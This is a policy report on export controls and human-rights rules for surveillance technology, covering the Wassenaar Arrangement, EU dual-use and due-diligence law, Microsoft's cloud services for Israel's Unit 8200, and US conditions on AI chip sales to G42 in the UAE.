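A better reason to hesitate is that face matching has many harmless uses and many suppliers. Peterson and Hoffman name producers in six member states (the United States, Sweden, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Russia) and in two non-members, China and Israel. If members controlled these products and China did not, some buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers, which already sell to more countries than anyone else.

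### What governments publish about licences

Nobody outside government can say how many sales the surveillance controls have stopped. The arrangement does not require members to publish their licensing decisions, and very few give details for dual-use items. Bromley and Maletta single out Britain and Switzerland, whose published figures are detailed enough to identify licences for surveillance tools. The Swiss figures also show refusals. Journalists have obtained more information through freedom-of-information requests, but a government can still keep its decisions secret, as Germany did when its parliament asked about the sale of phone-tapping software to Pakistan.

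According to the American rule of 2021, companies made 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million, under the existing product categories that the rule changed. Only 120 of these, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries where the bureau expected exporters to need a licence. The rule would therefore have let about 88 per cent of the 980 shipments go ahead without one. These figures leave out the new categories for intrusion software, which had no shipment records, and they do not show how many applications officials would have refused.

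Even a complete count of refused export licences could overstate or understate how much surveillance the controls prevented. A company that expects a refusal may turn the customer away or never apply, and the count would miss those lost sales. It would also include some buyers who will have found another supplier.

An exporting government can also grant a licence that limits how the buyer uses the product or who may receive it. Such conditions would be the most direct way for an exporter to pass on a norm. But they are no more public than licence refusals, and enforcing them would require the government to find out how a foreign intelligence service was using the software.

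### New controls without Russia's consent

Members have added no major surveillance category since 2019, although campaigners and officials have suggested several. SIPRI mentions systems that store communications data for later use by police, which have already been proposed for control under the arrangement. It also mentions services that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location, which the American senator Ron Wyden wanted the arrangement to cover. SIPRI thought political divisions among the members made a new entry for these location services unlikely.

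Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement harder, since Russia can block any change. The European Commission (2025) said that the international export-control bodies had agreed few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. Russia also has its own surveillance industry to protect. Bromley and Maletta found 11 Russian surveillance companies, eight of which make systems for handing users' communications to the authorities.

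The arrangement still updates its controls on less contentious products. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the annual meeting in December 2025 revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others. It also removed from the lists some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no change to the surveillance entries. The 2025 lists were still current in late November 2026, and the next meeting was due that December.

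Other members have found a way to add controls without Russia's agreement. EU law allows the Commission to update the EU's control list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of bodies like the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it does not say that every other member of those bodies must accept them too. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* describes a Commission White Paper that suggested using this power for items that a few countries had blocked. In May 2025 all the EU states told the Commission they had accepted more such commitments, and the items went onto the EU list that November.

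The Commission did the same in September 2026. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the update combined changes agreed in the international bodies with additional commitments by EU states. The update included advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, but the article mentions no surveillance tools. The method would work just as well for a new surveillance entry, but governments have so far used it where they see a military threat.

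Individual countries can also control items beyond the common list. Germany and Spain, for example, control the data-storage systems SIPRI mentions. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of such national lists, and under EU law other member states can require licences for the items on them, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A surveillance control could therefore spread from one European country to another without the agreement of Russia or even the whole EU.

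### Promises about human rights

Some governments made commitments outside the arrangement because it does not address human rights for dual-use items. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, and its supporters issued a code of conduct in March 2023. States that sign the code agree to consider human rights when they review exports of dual-use items that a buyer could misuse for serious abuses, and to share information about such risks. The code is voluntary, and no one can penalize a state for ignoring it when issuing a licence.

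The list had only described products, and the code adds a reason to refuse an export licence for them. The code could in principle also apply to facial recognition, but only where a government already requires a licence, because officials cannot weigh the human-rights risks of a sale that does not need their approval.

In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process, an effort led by Britain and France to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools, produced a second voluntary code. Bromley and Brockmann list 27 states that had endorsed it by March 2026. India and Israel, which have 16 of the world's 43 spyware makers according to Bromley and Maletta's survey, are not among them. Italy, which has another nine, did endorse it.

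The United States is also listed as a supporter, so it has not entirely abandoned this kind of commitment. But its Commerce Department appears to have dropped the facial recognition rule it proposed in 2024. That rule would have been the clearest extension of human-rights controls to a product that the Wassenaar list does not cover. Bromley and Maletta suggest that the EU could take over if American leadership weakens.

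By their count, 43 states, home to 68 per cent of the companies in their survey, have promised in some form to use export controls against transfers of surveillance tools that could enable abuses. The norm now has wide support, though it hardly existed in export control before 2011. That support still consists mostly of promises, since so few of the 43 states publish the decisions that would show whether they keep them.

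### Israel's spyware licences

Israel shows that a state can adopt the list without restraining its spyware exports. It is not a member of the arrangement, but it includes the dual-use list in its own export controls. It has 11 of the 43 spyware makers, more than any other country. The best known is NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone without its owner noticing. NSO cannot export Pegasus without a licence from Israel's defence ministry.

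Israeli officials had to approve sales of NSO's Pegasus spyware, yet it reached governments that used it against journalists and political opponents. Licensing therefore did not prevent the abuse that the human-rights codes are meant to address, and it made the Israeli government partly responsible. In December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users' devices, in a suit brought by WhatsApp's owner rather than an export authority.

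Israel has refused some sales. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had blocked the sale of Pegasus to Ukraine for fear of angering Russia, and had used export licences elsewhere to win diplomatic support. If so, the ministry restricted sales to protect Israel's foreign relations rather than the people a buyer might watch. The Wassenaar rules permit this because they let each government decide which sales serve its interests.

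The clearest tightening of controls came after American pressure. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021. Later that month, Israeli newspapers reported that Israel's defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell surveillance tools from 102 to 37. Israel had applied the Wassenaar list well before then. As with the Canadian company Sandvine, the threat of losing American business seems to have achieved more than the list's shared technical definitions.

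### How far the norm has spread

At least 22 countries outside the arrangement apply its dual-use list or the EU list that incorporates it, according to Bromley and Brockmann. One of them, Cyprus, must do so as an EU member. The others include Singapore, Malaysia, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 188 companies that make surveillance technology in Bromley and Maletta's survey, 147 are in Wassenaar member states and 31 are in countries that have adopted one of the two lists. The other 10 are Chinese, although the survey probably missed other Chinese makers.

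The norm that spyware and similar tools need a licence has thus spread well beyond the arrangement's members. Some of this spread was probably incidental. The EU list runs from nuclear equipment to lasers, and a country that copies all of it to reassure its trading partners may never have thought about surveillance. Even then, the licensing requirement lets officials stop a sale, makes exporters identify their customers, and allows prosecutors to charge companies that sell in secret.

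A norm of refusing sales to abusive governments has spread less, and the arrangement is not well suited to promoting it. Russia joined the consensus for all five surveillance entries, which suggests that a government could accept them without agreeing to any limit on surveillance itself. The EU list places no requirements on a country as a buyer. Pakistan and Kazakhstan both apply it to their own companies' exports, and both have bought national filtering systems from China's Geedge Networks.

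## European export rules and human-rights due diligence

The European Union goes further than the Wassenaar Arrangement by letting officials stop the sale of a surveillance product that is on no control list if the buyer is likely to use it for repression. Exporters and officials seem to have rarely used this power, which depends heavily on companies reporting their own customers and may not cover facial recognition on visible street cameras. A separate EU law will require very large companies to look for human-rights harm in their business, but it does not cover what a customer does with a product after buying it.

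### Repression as a reason for a licence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* sets common rules for exporting dual-use items, and national authorities apply them to individual sales. Companies need a licence to export anything on the EU's control list, which includes the Wassenaar surveillance entries. Article 5 adds a catch-all control for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". The regulation defines these as dual-use products "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by gathering or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

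The catch-all in Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation applies when the buyer may use an unlisted cyber-surveillance item for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. "Internal repression" comes from the EU's rules on arms exports and includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. The EU's older catch-all controls covered weapons of mass destruction, armies under embargo and parts for illegally exported arms. A legal study, *Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation*, therefore treats Article 5 as a departure from the traditional logic of export control.

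If the national authority tells a company that its product is or may be intended for repression, the company needs a licence to export it. If the company learns of such an intention through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) is the official notice of such national measures.

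The difference between awareness and suspicion matters in practice. The EU's guidelines for exporters define awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so the possibility alone is not enough. Under the guidelines, a company must also take steps to inform itself. Germany's export authority is stricter and warns companies that wilfully looking away "may be tantamount to awareness".

A company that investigates its customer thoroughly may find something it has to report and lose the sale, while a less careful competitor has nothing to report. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) similarly argues that notifying the authorities is against an exporter's interest. SIPRI found in October 2024 that the catch-all had seen little use, and thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand it. Better guidance would help confused companies but would not change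 the incentive to avoid notifying the authorities.

The regulation also has a gap for services. Its control on technical assistance, which includes training, repairs and advice, applies only to the same military and weapons uses as the older catch-alls. A European company could therefore train a foreign police force to run a surveillance system without a licence under that control, even if it knew the force planned to use the system for repression. Sending software updates abroad, by contrast, can itself count as an export.

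### How the guidelines treat faces and cameras

The Commission published its *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* in October 2024, after the member states' governments had approved the text (Council of the European Union, 2024). Under the guidelines, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Products for billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition.

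The export rules do not automatically cover facial and emotion recognition, because companies also use them for tasks such as checking identity. The rules could cover software that can monitor or analyse stored video, but only if its makers designed it mainly for covert surveillance. They do not cover an ordinary camera that films people in public, even at high resolution, because it does not collect data from an information or telecommunication system. They could cover a complete system that combines cameras with AI.

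The guidelines exclude video surveillance systems, but Human Rights Watch includes them among the unlisted products that the guidelines treat as possibly covered. The mistake is easy to make because the guidelines explain the exclusion under the heading for those products.

The word "covert" causes the most difficulty, because street cameras are visible. SIPRI doubts that facial recognition fed by visible cameras could meet the definition. Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for purposes that the people filmed do not know about. For example, a sign about traffic safety does not tell passers-by that police are comparing their faces with a list of activists. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because the definition depends on what the maker designed the product to do, and a licensing officer could reasonably decide that software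 for visible cameras was not designed for covert use. The guidelines contain no case studies, although businesses had asked the Commission for them.

### A police force asks for video analytics

Suppose a European company makes software that searches recorded street video. The software compares faces with a watch list, follows a person from camera to camera and estimates people's emotions. A police force outside the EU wants to buy the software through a local reseller and connect it to the force's existing cameras.

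The surveillance entries on the control list do not cover face matching, so the company would start by comparing its software with the regulation's definition. The software meets the requirement to analyse data from an information system, because the recordings it analyses are stored in one. The purpose for which the company developed it is harder to assess. The software could fall within Article 5 if it was written to help police follow people without their knowledge, but would probably fall outside it if it was written to count customers in shops.

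The company would next look at the buyer. The guidelines advise exporters to check a written end-use statement for how the buyer intends to use the product, and to learn about human rights in the destination country. The company should also consider whether the reseller might pass the software to someone else. Reports by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe can help it judge how serious past abuses were.

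These checks could reveal several warning signs. The company may have advertised the software for covert surveillance, police elsewhere may have misused a similar product, or the sale might extend a system already known for abuse. The buyer may also have close links to a repressive government, as every state police force under such a government does.

The next step depends on what the company learns. The last three rows of the table apply only if the software counts as a cyber-surveillance item.

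| What the company learns | Consequence under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| It developed the software for shops, and the police later found a use for it | Article 5 probably does not apply |
| The police have arrested government critics, but nothing connects this purchase with such arrests | The company has no EU-wide duty to notify, but may need a licence in a member state that acts on suspicion |
| The police want alerts when named opposition organizers join a protest, so that officers can detain them | The company must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
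| The national authority warns the company that the police may use the software for repression | The company needs a licence, even if its own checks found nothing |

Most real cases probably resemble the second row, since police are unlikely to write an unlawful purpose into their specifications. The catch-all is weakest in these cases, unless officials have intelligence about the buyer that the company lacks.

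The EU's arms-export rules require governments to refuse an export licence when there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. For dual-use items, the regulation requires governments only to take those rules into account. Other EU governments learn of a refusal and must consult the country that refused before they approve an essentially identical sale, although they can still approve it. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires no such consultation.

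The company could also turn down the order voluntarily. The guidelines advise exporters to stop activities that contribute to human-rights harm. But they provide for checks on the buyer only before and during the sale, and include no step for finding out a year later whose faces the police have put on the watch list.

### 293 licences and 13 refusals

In 2024, the latest year with figures, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). They issued 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 per cent of decisions. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and refused 20, or about 6 per cent.

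Of the 320 applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The remaining applications, about 23, include any for unlisted products subject to the catch-all, so the catch-all cannot have produced many applications in its third full year.

Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported no applications to export forensic tools, the phone-unlocking products that Serbian police used against activists. European companies may still have exported some. The Commission's method for counting cyber-surveillance items names five categories, and national authorities may choose whether to report other listed items.

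The Commission also publishes product types and destinations separately, so readers can't tell which country bought what. It told Human Rights Watch that only a few companies export such items, and that more detail could reveal who they are. That concern is plausible for figures from a small country with a single exporter, but less so for an EU-wide table, which could show how many interception systems went to each destination without naming the country that licensed them.

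Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests about surveillance exports to all 27 EU member states. Many answers were incomplete, but they revealed exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the Polish products as systems for listening to phone calls, and reports that Bulgarian companies had exported surveillance technology to more than twenty countries. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to rights violators* (2026) dates the Bulgarian licences to between 2018 and 2023, so some predate the new regulation.

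A licence shows that officials approved a sale, but it does not prove that the buyer misused the product. Even so, these cases suggest that widening the definition of surveillance technology would not be enough. Officials could already refuse to license the interception systems, but they approved sales despite the destinations' poor human-rights records. Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every licence application. It hopes to secure this through the Commission's evaluation of the regulation, which was due to begin by September 2026.

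### From the UN Guiding Principles to an EU directive

Export law deals with one sale at a time, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover a company's whole business. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote the principles after six years of consultations, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy.

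Under the principles, companies should carry out human-rights due diligence. A company should look for harm that its business causes or could cause, act on what it finds, check whether its action worked and report on it publicly. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should stop and help to repair the damage. If a customer uses the company's product to do harm, the company should use whatever influence it has to prevent that harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The responsibility continues after the sale, but the principles are not legally binding.

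The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), requires companies to deal with harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners in their "chains of activities". EU states must write these duties into national law before the duties apply to companies.

Lawmakers began to weaken the directive before that happened. In April 2025 a "stop-the-clock" law delayed it by a year, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains. In February 2026 the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) changed the original directive's substance as part of Omnibus I, a package meant to reduce the burden on business. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) compares the old and new thresholds, and Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the new dates.

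| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After the 2025 and 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion |
| Plan for the climate transition | Required | No longer required |
| Civil liability to victims | EU-wide rules | Left to national law |
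| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| First application to companies | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |

The amendments also cap fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*. The original directive required member states to set a maximum of at least 5 per cent.

The more important limit for surveillance exports was in the directive from the beginning. According to a summary by BHR Law, a company's chain of activities includes the suppliers who help make a product, but after that it covers only distribution, transport and storage. It therefore doesn't cover a police force's use of the product to search for protesters' faces. For export-controlled products, the directive's coverage ends even earlier, once officials have authorized the export.

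During negotiations on the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre urged lawmakers in *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* to include harm from the sale, use and maintenance of technology. Governments in particular resisted a wide definition, and the final text left out customers' use of technology.

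The higher thresholds change less for the surveillance trade than they first appear to, because most specialist makers of surveillance tools were probably too small for the 2024 directive as well. The large technology companies that remain covered do not have to examine what customers do with their products. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* still calls the narrowed law "a landmark shift for corporate accountability". That description fits the law's effect on supply chains, where companies have to look for abuses such as forced labour, but not its effect on surveillance exports.

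### Practices banned in Europe and products sold abroad

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including systems that infer people's religion or political opinions from biometric data and systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and most live facial recognition by police in public places.

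These bans apply to selling, supplying or using a system within the EU, but not to exporting it. A company in Paris could build software that guesses people's religion from their faces and sell it to an interior ministry outside the EU without breaking the AI Act, as long as nobody used the results in the EU. The company might still need an export licence under Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation, but only if the software counted as a covert surveillance tool and the company or the authorities knew enough about the buyer's plans.

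The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have extended the AI Act's bans to companies in the EU that sold prohibited systems abroad. The final act, adopted a year later, omitted the extension.

Supporters of an export ban argue that the EU prohibited these practices because they violate human dignity and basic rights, which people outside Europe also have. The developers are in the EU, so regulators can inspect their records much more easily than they can inspect a foreign police force. Supporters also argue that the present rule damages the EU's credibility. The EU expects Serbia to adopt an AI law modelled on its own, but until Serbia does so, a European company could legally sell Serbian police a system that the EU bans at home.

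One objection to a complete export ban is that the AI Act mostly bans uses, and the same product may also have lawful ones. Live facial recognition, for example, can lawfully be used to search for missing people, so a complete ban would deny foreign police a tool that European police can still buy. Opponents also argue that buyers would turn to China or other suppliers, that companies would move their development teams abroad, and that the EU has no right to set policing rules for other countries.

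Live facial recognition has lawful uses, which is a good reason to license its export rather than ban it. That argument is much weaker for software whose main function is to infer religion or political views from a face, since it is hard to think of a legitimate police need for that. Foreign buyers might well find such software elsewhere, but a ban would at least keep European engineers from building and maintaining it for them. A ban would restrict only what companies in the EU may sell, not how other countries police their citizens.

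An export ban would also not cover some controversial sales. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to police in Shanghai. A ban copied from the AI Act would have covered that sale only if the system searched live video, because the act restricts but does not prohibit police searches of recorded video.

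Article 9 of the export regulation lets each member state add facial recognition to its national control list, or prohibit its export, on human-rights grounds, without waiting for a change to the AI Act. Other EU countries can then require licences for the listed product too. Member states also avoid the argument about whether a visible camera can be covert, because Article 9 does not use the definition that requires covert surveillance.

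### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Companies can restrict how customers use their technology even when the law does not require it. Microsoft's standard terms, for example, forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025 the company applied this rule to Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency.

Journalists, rather than Microsoft's own checks, uncovered this use. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call reported that the unit had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system had been running since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Some sources said the recordings had helped the military choose targets for air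 strikes in Gaza.

In May, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

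Microsoft continued to do business with the Israeli military after the decision. Smith said the company would keep providing cybersecurity to Israel and other countries in the Middle East. The surveillance probably continued as well. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

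Microsoft's response partly met the UN Guiding Principles. It investigated the allegations, published its main findings and gave up some business, which is more than IBM, Dell or Cisco is known to have done for people tracked with their products in China. But it acted about three years after the storage began, under pressure from employees and the press, and Smith's announcement offered no remedy to the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

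Microsoft's explanation for the delay is partly convincing. Its reviewers looked at the company's own business records rather than the customer's files, because Microsoft promises not to read customers' data. Most customers would want that promise kept, and it also protects journalists and activists who use the same cloud. But Microsoft knew without opening any files that the customer was an intelligence agency whose job is to intercept communications, and that it was using an enormous amount of storage. That was reason enough to ask what the storage was for and to make the contract depend on the answer.

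EU law on exports, due diligence and AI would not have required Microsoft to ask how its customer was using its cloud, even though the recordings were stored in an EU country. The export rules on surveillance technology cover products specially designed for covert surveillance, which general cloud storage is not. The due diligence directive will cover a company of Microsoft's size from 2029, but a customer's use of its cloud falls outside the "chain of activities" that the directive requires companies to check. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. EU data protection law is more promising, because it can apply to personal data that a company processes in the EU even if the people concerned live elsewhere.

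Microsoft could switch off its services remotely, whereas Sandvine's devices stayed in use in Pakistan after the company left. But Microsoft could not stop the unit from moving the recordings elsewhere before the shutoff.

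## Conditions on American AI chips and cloud services in the United Arab Emirates

To buy advanced American AI chips, the Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese equipment and promised to meet American standards for security and for checking its customers. This is the clearest attempt so far to attach security and safety duties to an AI export. Most of the duties are meant to keep the technology from reaching China or being stolen. None of the published duties requires anyone to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, and the terms that bind G42 itself are largely secret. In July 2026 the United States let G42 buy chips without a licence until April 2027, which removed the usual way of adding new conditions.

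### Why chips give the exporter leverage

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. American export rules can apply to foreign-made goods, so a buyer cannot avoid them by ordering chips from Taiwan. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for such chips to a group of countries that included the UAE.

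The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would tolerate licence conditions to get the best technology, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. CSIS thought the United States had a strong bargaining position because China could not match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at scale.

The buyer also needs more chips after delivery, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them. A rule that the administration issued in January 2025 would have let an approved foreign company increase its computing power in a country eightfold by 2027. Officials expected that even with this increase, the company would be about a year behind the computing power that the most advanced models required. A country that fell out with Washington could keep its chips, but its data centres would soon be out of date, which gives Washington leverage that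 Sandvine did not have over Belarus.

### What G42 promised

G42 is an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi. Its parent is a private investment firm that belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Huawei had supplied servers for G42's data centres, but in December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out such purchases (Fortune, 2023). According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 had told American export officials that it would reduce its presence in China, and faced possible penalties if it did not.

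In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to a summary by Microsoft (2025), the agreement commits both to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

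The removal of Chinese equipment is the best-documented change. L'Orient Today's *Despite US demands, Abu Dhabi struggles to distance itself from Chinese tech*, citing CSIS, reports that workers dismantled Huawei equipment in front of Microsoft officials. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies. But a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees took them over, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024).

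The customer checks require G42 to find out who is using Microsoft's technology, according to *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024), a Reuters report in Atoll Times. They can expose a Chinese company that rents computing power through an intermediary. They are less useful when a supplier knows who the customer is but doesn't know what the customer is using the technology for, as happened with Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200.

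The promise on responsible AI is the vaguest. The United States had no general law on the subject in 2024, so it is unclear which American standard G42 had to meet. In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which researches and promotes standards for the Middle East and the developing world. The foundation may influence engineers and officials, but Microsoft does not describe it as having any power over G42.

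### Which terms are binding and which are public

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is "between two private companies", as Microsoft puts it, though both governments helped to shape it. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft would have to enforce them against a company that it supplies and partly owns, and on whose board it has a seat. The American government's power comes mainly from its decisions about chip exports.

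| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding on China, 2023 | G42, according to unnamed sources | Press reports |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | The two companies | Their list of its subjects |
| Chip export licences, 2024 and 2025 | The companies involved, under American law | Quantities and a general description of the conditions |
| Data-centre conditions, January 2025 | Companies that apply for a special status | The full text |
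| Rule on exports to the UAE, July 2026 | Exporters and approved buyers | The full text |

The most detailed public conditions are a template that G42 is not known to have accepted. They show what American officials considered adequate, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether G42 is keeping its commitments.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The template for these conditions comes from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

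Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The existing near-ban continued for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. All other countries, including the UAE, received a default allocation for 2025 to 2027, measured in processing power. A government that gave the United States security assurances could double its allocation to as many as 100,000 of the advanced chips then on sale, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The default was therefore about 50,000 chips.

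A company could get far more by becoming a "validated end user". By 2027 it could have the equivalent of about 320,000 of the same chips in each country, if it met the data-centre conditions and its government had an arrangement with Washington. The bureau said it chose this gradual approach so that it could understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the largest clusters of chips spread around the world.

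On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

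Much of the text nevertheless remained in the code. The worldwide licence requirement was still there in July 2026, although the bureau enforced it only for some countries and companies. The data-centre conditions remained in August, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

### A company with one million chips

The diffusion rule also limited where approved American and allied companies could put their own chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists these limits among the data-centre conditions. For example, an American cloud company with this approval might own one million equally powerful advanced chips.

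The company can install at most 50 per cent of its computing power, or 500,000 chips, outside the United States. At most 25 per cent, or 250,000 chips, can go to countries other than the United States and its 18 listed allies. None of these countries can have more than 7 per cent, so the company can install up to 70,000 chips in the UAE. To use its full allowance of 250,000, it would need data centres in at least four such countries, because three could take only 210,000.

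The limits apply to processing power rather than the number of chips. If half of the million chips were newer and twice as powerful as the rest, the company could install either 105,000 of the older chips or 52,500 of the newer ones in the UAE.

The allowance also grows with the company. Once the company in the first example had reached the limit, it would have to add 93,000 chips elsewhere to add 7,000 in the UAE. An allied company would face the 25 and 7 per cent limits but not the 50 per cent limit, which applied only to American companies and therefore did more to keep computing power in the United States than to make data centres safer.

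### Chip approvals since November 2025

The first licences went to Microsoft for its own data centres in the UAE. The company brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s under the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* then allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. According to Nvidia's published figures, the GB300 has more than twice the processing power of the leading chips of early 2025, so G42's approval alone was probably larger than the diffusion rule's default allocation for the whole UAE.

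Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. On 19 November 2025, the day of the announcement, the department said it was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* discussed making the requirements public as part of a clear plan for AI exports to the Gulf.

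The United States went much further for the UAE on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can do the same. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security must approve recipients by name, correcting some press reports that described the change as countrywide. The rule covers only the UAE, so it does not benefit the Saudi company Humain.

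The July rule sets no security, reporting or customer-check conditions for G42's licence-free chips. General American bans on certain users and uses still apply, and the promises to Microsoft and the terms of earlier approvals may too. G42 mainly faces a deadline, because its approval and Core42's expire on 6 April 2027. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. The rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If G42 becomes American, the United States will have more control over it, but may not have persuaded the UAE to adopt any rule for its other companies.

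Critics say G42 could end up renting its computing power to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the change in the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The terms are unpublished, so it is hard for outsiders to tell who is right.

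Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the export rule, which promises favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). That is a good reason to make the terms public, though it does not prove that the investment influenced the rule.

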